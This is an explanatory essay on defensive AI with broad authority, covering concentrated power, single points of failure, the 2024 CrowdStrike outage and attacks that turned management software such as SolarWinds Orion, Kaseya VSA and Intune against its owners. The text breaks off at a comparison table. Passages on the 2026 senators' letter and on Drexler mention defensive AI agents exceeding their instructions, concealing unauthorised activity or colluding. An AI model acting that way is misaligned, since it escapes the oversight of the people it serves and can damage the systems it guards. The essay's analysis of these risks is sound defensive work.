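# Defensive AI with broad authority: concentrated power, single-point failure and ways to divide control

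## What is a broad-authority defensive AI, and why would anyone build one?

A defensive AI is an AI system that people use to detect, prevent or stop attacks on computers, infrastructure or people. Most defensive AI is narrow. For example, a spam filter reads incoming mail and moves some of it to a separate folder, and its worst mistake is a lost message. A defensive AI has broad authority when the system, or its operator, has permission to see many kinds of data and act on many systems. A bounded service, by contrast, has a fixed task, limited data, limited permissions and its own controller.

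Broad authority appeals to defenders because attacks spread from one system to another. An intruder who gets in through a contractor's laptop may end up in the payroll database, and a defender who can watch only one of the two will miss part of the attack. But anyone who gains control of an AI with broad authority can reach everything it can, and an error in the AI can affect all the same systems.

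### Seeing, deciding and acting

Authority over a network consists of three powers, which engineers can grant separately. The power to see is access to data, such as logs, messages, camera feeds and records of who opened which file. The power to decide is the authority to determine what the data mean and how to respond. The power to act is control over the systems, such as permission to disconnect a machine, lock an account or install software.

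A hospital might have ward computers, a patient-record database, a radiology file server, and drug pumps that take their settings over the network. If the file server starts rewriting thousands of files at three in the morning, the cause could be ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. It could also be a badly scheduled backup job.

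A system that can only see will record the burst of activity and the account behind it. It can leak diagnoses or staff emails, which is serious, but it cannot stop the server or anything else. A system that can only decide takes a description of the event and returns a verdict, such as "ransomware, disconnect the server". If the verdict is wrong, the night technician may still remember the backup and leave the server connected. A system that can only act can do serious damage, but only when someone else gives it a command.

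Putting all three powers in one system is attractive because the disconnection can follow the first strange write within seconds, without waking anybody. But when separate parties hold the powers, a harmful act usually needs two things to go wrong, such as a false alarm and a technician who believes it. When one system holds them all, a single fault is enough, and that system may also keep the logs needed to work out what happened. The combination also helps an abuser. Someone who can lock accounts can do much more harm if they have the duty roster, because they then know which surgeon to lock out and when.

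### Misuse, capture and failure

Broad authority creates three dangers. Misuse means that the rightful controller abuses the system. For example, the hospital's managers might search the access logs to find the nurse who spoke to a journalist. Capture means that an outsider takes over the system. A criminal could steal an administrator's password and order every ward computer off the network. Failure means that the system goes wrong by itself. After an update, it might classify the pharmacy software as malicious and block it on every machine. Failure also includes cases where an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) exceeds its instructions without an outsider's prompting.

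Hospital staff may be unable to tell capture from failure, because their screens go dark either way, and they may not notice misuse at all. But these dangers need different remedies. Improving accuracy reduces failure but doesn't prevent misuse, and it even helps a manager who is using the system to hunt for a whistleblower. Stronger login checks keep outsiders out but don't stop misuse by the rightful controller. Courts can restrain a hospital board far more easily than an anonymous criminal group abroad. Anyone proposing a way to make a defensive AI safe should therefore specify which danger it protects against.

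### Privilege and how to limit it

Security engineers have older terms for these problems. A privilege is permission to do something on a computer, such as reading or changing a file. The blast radius of an error or a stolen credential is the number and importance of the systems it can affect. A single point of failure is a component whose loss or corruption brings down everything that depends on it. A component with a large blast radius is often a single point of failure too, but the two properties are separate. The hospital's login server is a single point of failure because nobody can work when it stops, even though it never touches a drug pump. A maintenance program with administrator rights on every computer has a very large blast radius, even if the hospital could manage without it for a month. A defensive AI has both properties if it guards the whole network and the whole network relies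 on it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for protecting stored data, including the two classic limits on privilege. One of these, least privilege, gives every program and every user only the permissions that the task requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident, but it also leaves auditors fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege. The paper gives the example of an airline whose reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the full list of reservations. Police who want the list must go to the right level of management, which protects passengers from casual surveillance.

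The other limit is the two-key rule, which Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege and credit to Roger Needham. It is usually called separation of duties when different people hold the keys. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, and so does a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Once separate people, programs or organisations hold the keys, Saltzer and Schroeder write, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the protection. These three correspond fairly well to failure, capture and misuse, and two keys help against all of them if the keyholders are independent.

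Least privilege limits a system to the permissions its task requires, so it sets no limit until someone defines the task. A system assigned to "find weaknesses in the radiology server" needs few permissions, but one assigned to "protect the hospital" can need nearly all of them and still comply with the principle. The argument over broad authority is largely about how big the task should be. Saltzer and Schroeder also treated a violation of their principles as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design carefully, rather than as absolutely forbidden, so a strong enough case could justify an exception.

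### The case for broad defence

The most ambitious version of that case goes far beyond hospitals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) asked how the world could stay secure if some people built superintelligent agents (AI systems far more capable than humans) that did not share human values. Drexler, then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to arrive mainly as a large collection of services that perform bounded tasks, with no single mind in charge. Section 32 of his report applies those services to defence.

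Drexler argues that if highly capable services come before dangerous autonomous agents, defenders can use the services to prepare while they have no opponent of comparable ability. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a "superpower" as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Intelligence alone doesn't confer a superpower in this sense, because a highly intelligent attacker could face many defenders that are just as intelligent and have more resources.

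Drexler proposes four steps of preparation:

1. A design competition comes first. AI "red teams" invent attacks and AI "blue teams" invent defences. The organisers tilt the simulated physics in the attackers' favour while giving the proposed defences far greater resources, so that designs which hold up have a wide margin of safety.
2. Defenders deploy the resulting security services in advance, with more computing power and equipment than they expect to need.
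3. Continuing surveillance of the physical world collects enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could do. It does not have to reveal what that actor intends.
4. Continuing security measures block threats before they mature. Crude measures might demand harsh intervention or tight limits on everyone's physical resources, while well-designed ones could be milder.

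The third and fourth steps contain the best reason for joining the power to see with the power to act, which is that a defender who sees more may need less force. A defender who can establish that a laboratory lacks the equipment for a weapon can leave it alone, while one who knows little about what others could build has to restrict them all heavily. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", on which some future invention could make mass destruction easy unless policing becomes far more effective, also supports joining the two powers.

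Drexler calls this an abstract sketch. The services are to be "impartial, genuinely defensive", and the proposal depends mostly on that condition, because misuse and capture are exactly the ways in which a security service stops being impartial. Drexler raises but sets aside the questions of who appoints the controllers, what law binds them, and how powerful states would come to accept the arrangement, noting that these questions extend to the entrenchment of constitutional orders. Section 32 also does not call for one central system. In it, Drexler rejects the idea of a single AI agent taking control of the world on humanity's behalf, partly because powerful actors would probably strike before the attempt succeeded. The section therefore contains a strong case for broad *defence*, meaning wide coverage and ample force, but hardly any case for putting that defence under one controller.

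Drexler's later essays fill in part of the gap. *Security without Dystopia* (2024) warns of secretive agencies that exceed their legitimate authority, and of a central power that can watch and suppress any challenge. The retrospective *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes an organisation in which competing AI systems draft plans, humans choose among them, specialised systems carry out parts of the plans with defined authority and resources, and others monitor the results. For surveillance, it suggests filtered queries, automatic redaction, time limits on access and permissions that several parties must grant together. These proposals are sensible, but the essay does not test whether a defence built from them would still be fast enough.

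### The demand in late 2026

Demand for defensive AI today comes from the fact that software has many flaws and AI finds them quickly. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects near-term advances to favour attackers, because AI shortens the key stages of an attack and lowers the skill needed to exploit a flaw. It also warns that without AI-enabled defences, critical infrastructure would face autonomous attacks on a scale that human defenders cannot handle.

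In October 2026 AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites, and governments and companies shut down sites to repair them. On 17 November two US senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, asked for a national response in a letter to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on superintelligence (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The senators noted that installing repairs across connected systems can take weeks or months. They asked for tools that continuously find weaknesses, develop and test fixes, and detect and block attacks before they spread, and they wanted banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses to have these tools as well as the largest technology firms. They also proposed a "grand challenge", a national contest to show that AI can shorten the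 time it takes to protect systems effectively after a critical flaw is discovered.

The tools in that request see, decide and act, but the senators did not ask for a single national system, and half of the letter is about restraining the tools. They wrote that defensive agents can exceed their instructions, introduce dangerous code or conceal unauthorised activity. They wanted the government's standards institute, NIST, to set limits on agents' access and permissions and to require continuous monitoring.

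There was already some evidence that defence can do damage without an attacker. Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, reported Clayton's explanation for a run of outages at major banks, technology companies and airlines. He said that institutions were patching flaws that AI scanners had found, on a much larger scale than before, and some systems were "not coming back as expected". If Clayton is right, these were failures in the sense used above, and they happened even though each institution was repairing its own systems. A central system that installed the same fixes everywhere would save time, but it would take away each institution's chance to wait to see how the first installations went.

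Three days after the senators wrote, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for Congress, released *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). It describes how defenders use AI to analyse network traffic, scan for newly known weaknesses, find flaws in source code and work through large volumes of network information. These uses mostly help defenders see what is happening, with some help in deciding what to do. GAO's experts found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so a buyer has little basis for deciding how much authority to give a product. Several also complained that organisations share too little data, which is an argument for integration.

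A few of the 16 policy options that GAO lists concern the power to act. One would require human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI initiates. This form of separation of duties helps against failure, but helps much less against misuse if the person who authorises the actions is the one who wants to abuse the system. Another would establish a fallback, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, for when the AI breaks down or behaves in unintended ways. A fallback keeps the AI from becoming a single point of failure, but it does not limit the damage from what the AI has already done.

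European governments that rely on American models for defence could also lose access to them. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urge the European Union to invest in AI defences and real-time monitoring, and to depend less on American models. They cite a US export-control order, in force when they wrote in July 2026, that required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its strongest models. The order in effect disabled both models for every customer. A defence built on them would have stopped working, however well its operators had secured it.

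### What dividing authority would have to achieve

Suppose two designs face the same attacks. In one, a single controller runs a system that sees, decides and acts across every network it protects. In the other, separate controllers run services of limited scope that exchange warnings and requests. Can the second design stop about as many attacks, about as quickly, while reducing the worst damage any one part could do if it were misused, captured or faulty?

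"Separate" has a strict meaning here. Two programs under one administrator count as one for misuse, because the same person commands both, and as one for capture if the same stolen password opens both. Two programs with different owners but the same underlying AI model may count as one for failure, because they can make the same mistake at the same time, which engineers call correlated failure. Separately owned AI systems might even collude, though Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent this. Drexler favours neither design, noting that centralising strong capabilities makes central control easier, while spreading complementary ones across organisations makes those organisations depend on each other and lets them see into each other's work.

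The downside of dividing control also varies with the attack. Waiting ten minutes for a second approval makes almost no difference when a software fix will take weeks to install, but a hospital may lose its records in that time if ransomware is already encrypting its radiology files.

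## How can one faulty security update stop millions of machines?

Acting everywhere at once can also cause widespread damage, as it did with Falcon, a security product made by the American company CrowdStrike. Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a small file describing a new attack technique. The file crashed the sensors, and each crash took down the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million machines had already received it and failed. No attacker was involved, so this was a failure in the sense used earlier.

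### Why security software runs in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory and hardware, and it can stop any other program. Ordinary programs, such as web browsers, run outside it in "user mode", where Windows can close a faulty program and keep running. A kernel driver is software that Windows loads into the kernel, with the kernel's privileges. Many drivers operate hardware such as graphics cards, but security companies write them too.

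Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), published eight days after the outage, explains why security tools use kernel drivers. A kernel driver can see activity across the whole machine, including every new process and every changed file, and can block an action before it happens. It can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs, and it may handle heavy network traffic faster. It is also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator powers, which helps protect the security tool from capture.

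Running security software in the kernel makes a computer less resilient, because kernel code cannot fail and restart as a browser can. Everything else on the machine depends on the kernel, so when a driver tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows halts the whole computer and shows the "blue screen". A fault in Falcon could therefore stop even machines that did not need Falcon for their ordinary work.

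### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. Code updates are new versions of the sensor, including its AI models. In 2024, CrowdStrike released these first to its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates are data files that list patterns of behaviour for the existing code to look for. CrowdStrike released these without stages and customers could not delay them, so even a company that kept its sensors a version behind could receive new content immediately.

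In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike correctly stressed that such a file contains configuration data and "is not code or a kernel driver". But code in the kernel reads that data and acts on it, so bad data can crash the machine just as bad code can.

The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of the sensor gained the ability to detect misuse of named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces what happened next:

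1. CrowdStrike's engineers defined a template for the new detections with 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests did not expose the mismatch, partly because they put a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The first content file to use the template, in March, and three more in April also had wildcards there, and all of them worked.
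3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of patterns. One required a specific match in the 21st field.
4. An automatic checker, the Content Validator, compared the new patterns with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the patterns passed.
5. On each computer, the sensor held a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input. The next time Windows reported named-pipe activity, the sensor looked for a 21st address, and no line of code checked whether the list was that long. It picked up whatever lay next in memory and treated it as an address. The code did check that the address was not zero, which it wasn't. But the address led to no valid memory, and Windows halted.

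Programmers call this error an out-of-bounds read. Microsoft's engineers reached the same diagnosis from crash reports, so CrowdStrike is not the only source for it.

CrowdStrike had several layers of checking, but they were not independent. The validator relied on the same wrong definition as the template, and the successful spring releases used the same wildcard that had hidden the problem in testing. According to its preliminary review, the company released the July file based on the March stress test, its trust in the validator and those earlier successes. All three had the same blind spot. This was a correlated failure within one company's quality control, and a fourth check built on the same definition would not have helped.

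### Why the machines stayed down

Restarting an affected computer led to another crash because the sensor had saved the faulty file on the disk. Windows loads Falcon's driver early in start-up, and the driver read the file again. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that some machines restarted endlessly, while others stopped in recovery mode. The corrected file protected computers that came online after 05:27 UTC, but a machine that kept crashing during start-up had little chance to download it.

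The repair was simple. A technician started the machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and deleted the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. But TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that somebody had to do this by hand on every computer unless the organisation could automate it. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, three days into the outage.

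CrowdStrike reported in its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level in the week before the update on 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 29 July figure is close to full recovery. The 24 July figure overstates the recovery among crashed machines, because it also counts sensors on machines that never crashed. If a third of the machines had crashed, for example, a 3% shortfall overall would mean that 9% of those were still down after five days.

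Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were so wide because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. Airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets and emergency services all lost computers. CIO Dive puts the losses at more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies (the largest American firms by revenue) alone, but gives no source. The figure also leaves out public hospitals, government agencies and smaller businesses. It is a rough indication that the total ran to billions.

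### How the defensive purpose made it worse

CrowdStrike had a security reason for each of the choices that made the outage so large. Falcon ran in the kernel to see attacks early and resist sabotage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that the July file targeted malicious named pipes used by the tools with which intruders control computers they have broken into. The file went out immediately because these pipes had just appeared in real attacks. An attacker who has just changed technique has an advantage until defenders catch up, and CrowdStrike argues that it has to respond as fast as attackers move.

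Wide adoption also improves protection, because CrowdStrike learns from attacks on tens of thousands of organisations. An attack on a bank in one country can help protect a hospital in another. This is the argument for integrated defence on a commercial scale. But a faulty detection update goes through the same channel and reaches every customer as quickly as a good one. CrowdStrike could have made the outage much smaller by giving up deep access, instant delivery or its large customer base, but each choice would have sacrificed some protection.

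### Monoculture and its defenders

Security researchers call it a software monoculture when a great many computers run the same software. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Dan Geer and several other security experts brought the idea to wide attention in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, most were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time, and that the only remedy was to avoid the monoculture. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after the report came out (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

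Microsoft's Scott Charney replied that uniformity also helps defenders. According to IT World Canada, he said that a company with a single supplier can install fixes more easily and spends less on training staff. Geer answered that some people will always fail to install fixes, and their infected machines can then cause trouble across the internet. Organisations that had chosen different software would at least be safe from those attacks.

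Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later moved partway towards Charney's view. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, wrote that large worms fail to infect everyone, partly because defenders can develop and distribute patches and antivirus updates quickly. He also thought the original argument had understated the cost of diversity. He argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators.

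The CrowdStrike outage weakens this reply, because the quick, uniform update caused the damage. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes missed the update and were safe. But the outage doesn't fully support the 2003 report either, since more than 99% of Windows machines kept working. The uniformity that mattered was that many critical organisations had chosen the same security product.

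A hospital could reduce that risk by running Falcon on half its computers and a competitor's product on the rest. It would need staff who understand both, and it might still have to stop work if the login server was in the half that crashed. In 2006 Microsoft announced a cheaper kind of variety for Windows Vista, which would scramble the arrangement of its code so that an attack that works on one copy may fail on the next. This defends against attackers, but it doesn't help when the supplier sends every copy the same faulty instruction.

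### Staged rollout and its price

Machines can also differ in when they receive an update. In a staged rollout, the supplier sends the update to a small group of machines (a "ring"), checks for problems, and continues to larger rings only if it finds none. All the machines end up with the same software, so administrators keep most of the savings that Charney and Schneier had in mind.

If CrowdStrike had first sent its July file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and held it there for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The rest would have kept running, but they would have gone without protection against the new technique during that hour. The same delay would apply to every update, though nearly all updates are sound.

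An hour's hold could have been enough to catch this fault, even though CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the real file. To stop a rollout, a person or an automatic rule only has to notice that thousands of sensors went silent soon after an update, without diagnosing the cause. This fault also appeared quickly, the next time a program used a named pipe. A fault that appears only during the monthly payroll run would get through an hour's hold, and one that affects only airline check-in desks might too if the first ring consists of office laptops.

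Simple arithmetic shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an update is faulty enough to crash the machines that receive it, and *C* the harm from one crashed machine. Let *q* be the chance that attackers use the new technique to break into a given unprotected machine during the hold, and *B* the harm from one break-in. If the first ring reliably reveals the fault, holding the update back does more good than harm roughly when

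*p* × *C* > *q* × *B*.

Suppose one update in 10,000 is this bad and a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash. The hour's wait is then worthwhile as long as *q* is below one in 100,000, or about 84 break-ins among the 8.4 million waiting machines. Intruders who choose their targets one at a time may stay under that limit, but a worm that spreads by itself could pass it within minutes.

The formula adds up harm machine by machine, so it understates the benefit of staging. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another hospital, unless its computers have failed too. The formula also suggests that suppliers need a faster route for emergency updates. Engineers would write those updates in a hurry and test them least, so the route would need its own limits.

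### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

Five of CrowdStrike's six findings from the outage concern the defect and the tests that missed it. The company now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, tests every field with specific values, and tests each new set of patterns rather than only the first of its kind. It also added the missing length check to the sensor and began correcting the validator. These repairs should prevent the same mistake and some similar ones.

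The remaining finding was that content updates should go out in stages. This is the more important reform because it limits the damage from unforeseen faults. New content now passes through successive rings, with a waiting period at each, and CrowdStrike rolls it back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install it, which could create new risks. If every cautious hospital picks the last ring, the early rings will contain few machines like theirs. A customer who delays for weeks also becomes one of the stragglers Geer worried about.

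In July 2024, Microsoft first advised security companies to keep only a small component in the kernel, for collecting data and blocking attacks. Everything else would move into user mode, including the reading of content files, the step that crashed Falcon. Microsoft later said it would require security companies to release their updates gradually. It also built Quick Machine Recovery, a tool that remotely repairs computers that cannot start.

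The largest change is the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products do more work outside the kernel. Microsoft planned a private preview for July 2025, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), and released the platform for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) says that Windows watches for events and reports them to the security product, which runs in user mode and can block them. The first version covers areas such as files, processes and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Microsoft's list does not include network traffic, which many security drivers also monitor. Windows has ways to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, which should help with restart loops like those seen in 2024.

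Adoption has barely begun. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products on the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft's own Defender will use the platform only in preview that quarter, and four other companies plan releases in the first half of the year. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu calls the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has, so the company evidently does not intend to abandon its driver yet.

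Security suppliers have good reasons to be cautious about giving up their kernel drivers. Before the release, the Windows expert Pavel Yosifovich told CIO Dive that a kernel driver can stop a malicious process before it does anything, while a user-mode program learns of the process only afterwards. The platform's blocking functions seem designed to close that gap. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out that a security product in user mode has no more power than the malware it is trying to stop, so the malware can try to shut it down first. Ransomware gangs already use tools that disable security products. Windows offers special protection for security processes in user mode, but suppliers will want to see that protection withstand real attacks first.

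The platform will also make rival security products depend on the same Microsoft interface, so a fault there could affect all of them at once. The change is probably still worthwhile, because every Windows machine already depends on Microsoft's kernel code and fewer outside companies will be adding their own. But the platform protects mainly against crashes. A security product in user mode can still block the wrong program on every computer it protects, either because of a bad update or because an intruder has taken over its control console.

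## How do attackers turn management software against its owners?

Administrators in an organisation with thousands of computers control them through a management plane, which consists of a central console and its software. They use the console to install updates, run commands, lock accounts and erase lost laptops. A small program on each machine carries out the orders. It can check that an order comes from the console, but not whether the person using the console is the real administrator or an attacker who has stolen the administrator's password.

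An attacker who captures the management plane doesn't have to break into machines one at a time. The attacker can capture it by corrupting an update at the software's vendor, so that customers install the malicious code themselves, or by stealing or forging an administrator's authority and then giving ordinary orders. Both methods matter for defensive AI, because an AI that patches and isolates machines across a network either works through management software or is itself a form of it. Attackers already target AI tools. In October 2026, thieves hijacked one at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

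### Corrupting the vendor's update

The best-known corrupted update involved Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks from the American company SolarWinds. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a back door. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds signed the tainted versions and released them to customers. A digital signature proves that a file comes from the vendor and hasn't been altered since it was signed. It gave no protection here because the hackers made their change before the signing.

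SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed the tainted versions. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1% of 18,000.

The gap came from the hackers' own choices. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks, then reported which network it was on, and the hackers picked the targets worth pursuing. Each further break-in took skilled work and risked exposing the whole operation. The 18,000 is therefore the better measure of how far the damage could have spread, because the smaller number reflects how much of its access one patient spy agency wanted to use. A ransomware gang would have had less reason to hold back, and AI agents that could do the follow-up work would ease the shortage of skilled people.

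The hackers' restraint also kept them hidden for about nine months after the first tainted update. They were discovered in December 2020, when the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to Orion.

In January 2026 attackers took the same route through eScan, an antivirus product made by MicroWorld Technologies. They broke into a regional update server and added a malicious file, which customers' machines downloaded during a two-hour window on 20 January. According to *How a Compromised eScan Update Enabled Multi‑Stage Malware and Blockchain C2* (Ng, 2026), the malware changed settings on each machine to block later eScan updates. The company therefore could not repair those machines through its usual update system.

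Ng works for Darktrace, which sells network monitoring. On the day of the attack, its product detected customers' machines downloading eScan updates and then contacting an unfamiliar server, whose address dated from November 2025. The product blocked the connections where customers had allowed it to act automatically. This is a vendor's account of its own product and covers only its customers, but it is a case of one company's security service containing the damage from another's corrupted service. Darktrace's product needed some power to act to do this, and an attacker could try to corrupt its updates too.

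### Stealing or forging an administrator's authority

Many small firms hire a managed service provider, a company that looks after the computers of dozens of customers from one console. In 2021 many providers used VSA, software made by the American company Kaseya. On 2 July, the criminal group REvil exploited flaws that let it control providers' VSA servers without a valid login. It used the servers to send ransomware, disguised as a routine update, to customers' machines. Kaseya had advised customers to exempt VSA's working folders from antivirus scans, which made the attack easier.

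Kaseya said the attack hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses that depended on them. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier that looked after its tills used Kaseya's VSA software. The ransomware group REvil demanded $70 million and claimed to have infected more than a million systems, a figure nobody confirmed. Kaseya learned of the attack within hours, shut down its cloud service as a precaution and told customers to switch off their servers.

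Attackers targeted this kind of software again in 2026. A flaw in N-central, a similar product from N-able, let outsiders take over an administrator's account without logging in. According to the security company GajShield, N-able thought it had fixed the flaw, but another way of exploiting it still worked. The first safe version came out on 2 August. Administrators who had promptly installed the earlier fix were still exposed, and probably less watchful than before.

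The security firm Huntress investigated one case in which attackers used a provider's N-central server to enter nine customer organisations. They reached one machine in each, listed the programs running on it and disconnected. N-able warned that elsewhere the attackers had installed software on some machines that gave them a separate way back in, so repairing the N-central server would not remove them. When GajShield wrote, N-able had not disclosed how many servers the attackers had reached or when they had started. GajShield also points out that a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, may not help against a flaw like this, because the attacker bypasses the normal login.

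Researchers at Blackpoint Cyber, another security firm, found that intruders could sign in as technicians on some servers running SimpleHelp, a remote-support program, by forging digital identity tokens. These servers accepted tokens from another service but didn't check the signature that proves who issued them. In the case Blackpoint investigated, the intruders planted malware that searched for passwords and keys to cloud services, code repositories and AI coding assistants. These credentials can give access to systems that the SimpleHelp server never managed.

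eSecurity Planet's *RMM Phishing Campaign Spans 46 Countries as Attackers Abuse Trusted IT Tools* (2026) cites a 2025 warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that ransomware gangs had probably used an older SimpleHelp flaw to attack a supplier of billing software for utilities. The attack also harmed the supplier's customers.

Other attackers bring their own management software. In the campaign that eSecurity Planet describes, they used fake invoices and tax documents to persuade people to install genuine remote-management software, which gave the attackers access. Security products have trouble detecting this because real support staff use the same programs. Detection depends on establishing who authorised the software, which is harder when an organisation permits several such programs.

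These cases suggest that dividing control does not always make a defence safer. The captured VSA servers belonged to dozens of separate companies, but REvil took them over on the same day because they all ran the same flawed code. The owners also had to install repairs themselves. In February 2026, attackers similarly exploited a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, another maker of remote-support software, which let them run commands without logging in. BeyondTrust had already repaired the servers it hosted, but customers with their own servers had to install the fix.

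A vendor that hosts every customer's console can repair them all at once, but a thief who obtained the vendor's credentials might reach every customer. If the vendor stops a service, everyone who uses it is also affected. In October 2026, ConnectWise, which also makes management software, suspended its Cloud Backup service after service providers reported that an attacker had used compromised credentials to enter customers' Microsoft 365 environments (Jones, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*). The suspension was a reasonable precaution, but it interrupted the backups that customers would need if an intruder deleted their files.

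### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026, intruders used Microsoft Intune to erase devices belonging to Stryker, a medical technology company with about 56,000 employees. Stryker managed its computers and phones with Intune, a cloud service with a single web console. Intune can erase a device remotely, which protects confidential files when somebody loses a laptop.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported the same day that the attackers had used Intune, citing an anonymous source. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays a fuller account from an unnamed person who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. That person said the intruders compromised an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft cloud. They then used the new account to order the wipe. According to the security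 company SOCRadar, which cites the same BleepingComputer report, the wipe ran from 05:00 to 08:00 UTC, which works out at more than 400 devices a minute.

An account that only manages devices should not be able to appoint a Global Administrator. Either the first account had more power than its task required, or the intruders took a further step that the published reports leave out. Least privilege would have been a much better defense in the first case.

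Krebs on Security cited an Irish newspaper's report that the attack also wiped the personal phones of employees who had Microsoft Outlook on them. An employee who connects a personal phone to an employer's system may give the employer, and anyone who takes over its management console, the power to erase the phone.

A hacking group called Handala took credit, claiming to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* later repeated the 200,000 figure as fact, but BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000. Eight days after the attack, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two of the group's websites, and said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security controlled them.

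Stryker's filings and public updates give no total for wiped devices. The closest to a confirmed figure is the 40,000 wiped laptops that chief executive Kevin Lobo mentioned in Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He also mentioned computers and phones, without counting them. With those included, a total near 80,000 is plausible, or about 1.4 devices per employee. Handala's figure would mean more than 3.5 per employee, which is hard to believe even if it includes servers. Its claim about 79 countries doesn't fit either, since Stryker's website listed employees in 61.

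Early reports described an attack without malware, and Stryker repeatedly wrote in its website's *Customer Updates* (2026) that it had no sign of any. It corrected this in its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 23 March, a notice to investors. Investigators had found a malicious file that the intruder used to run commands and hide activity inside the network, although the file could not spread. Stryker also widened its description of the disruption from its Microsoft systems to its corporate network more generally.

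According to the published evidence, the intruder erased devices with an ordinary Intune command and used malware to stay hidden, although the Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack". A security product that looks only for malicious files might have caught the malware, but it would not have flagged the wipe. Stryker has not said when the intruder first got in.

Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks. It rescheduled some operations because it could not ship the custom implants in time. First-quarter sales fell about $317 million short of analysts' forecasts, Healthcare Dive reported, though the company expects to make up most of the lost sales during the year.

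According to Stryker, its products kept working. Its defibrillators and surgical robots did not depend on the office network, and several hospital communication systems ran on customers' own equipment or in separate Amazon and Google clouds. One of those systems used Microsoft's identity service for logins, but the attack did not affect those logins. Separation limited the attack because the console that managed the sales team's laptops could not also reach the equipment in an operating theatre.

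Some Maryland hospitals suspended their connections to Stryker anyway, fearing the damage would spread. Prosecutors quoted by The Record said that clinicians were told to rely on radio and verbal descriptions, and that the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care. A hospital cannot easily verify a supplier's internal boundaries during an attack. If Stryker's customers had been able to check those boundaries beforehand, fewer might have disconnected.

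A week after the attack, CISA (2026) advised organisations to limit each administrator's permissions, use login checks that resist phishing, and require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Entry point | Authority inherited | Machines or organisations reached | Time to detection |
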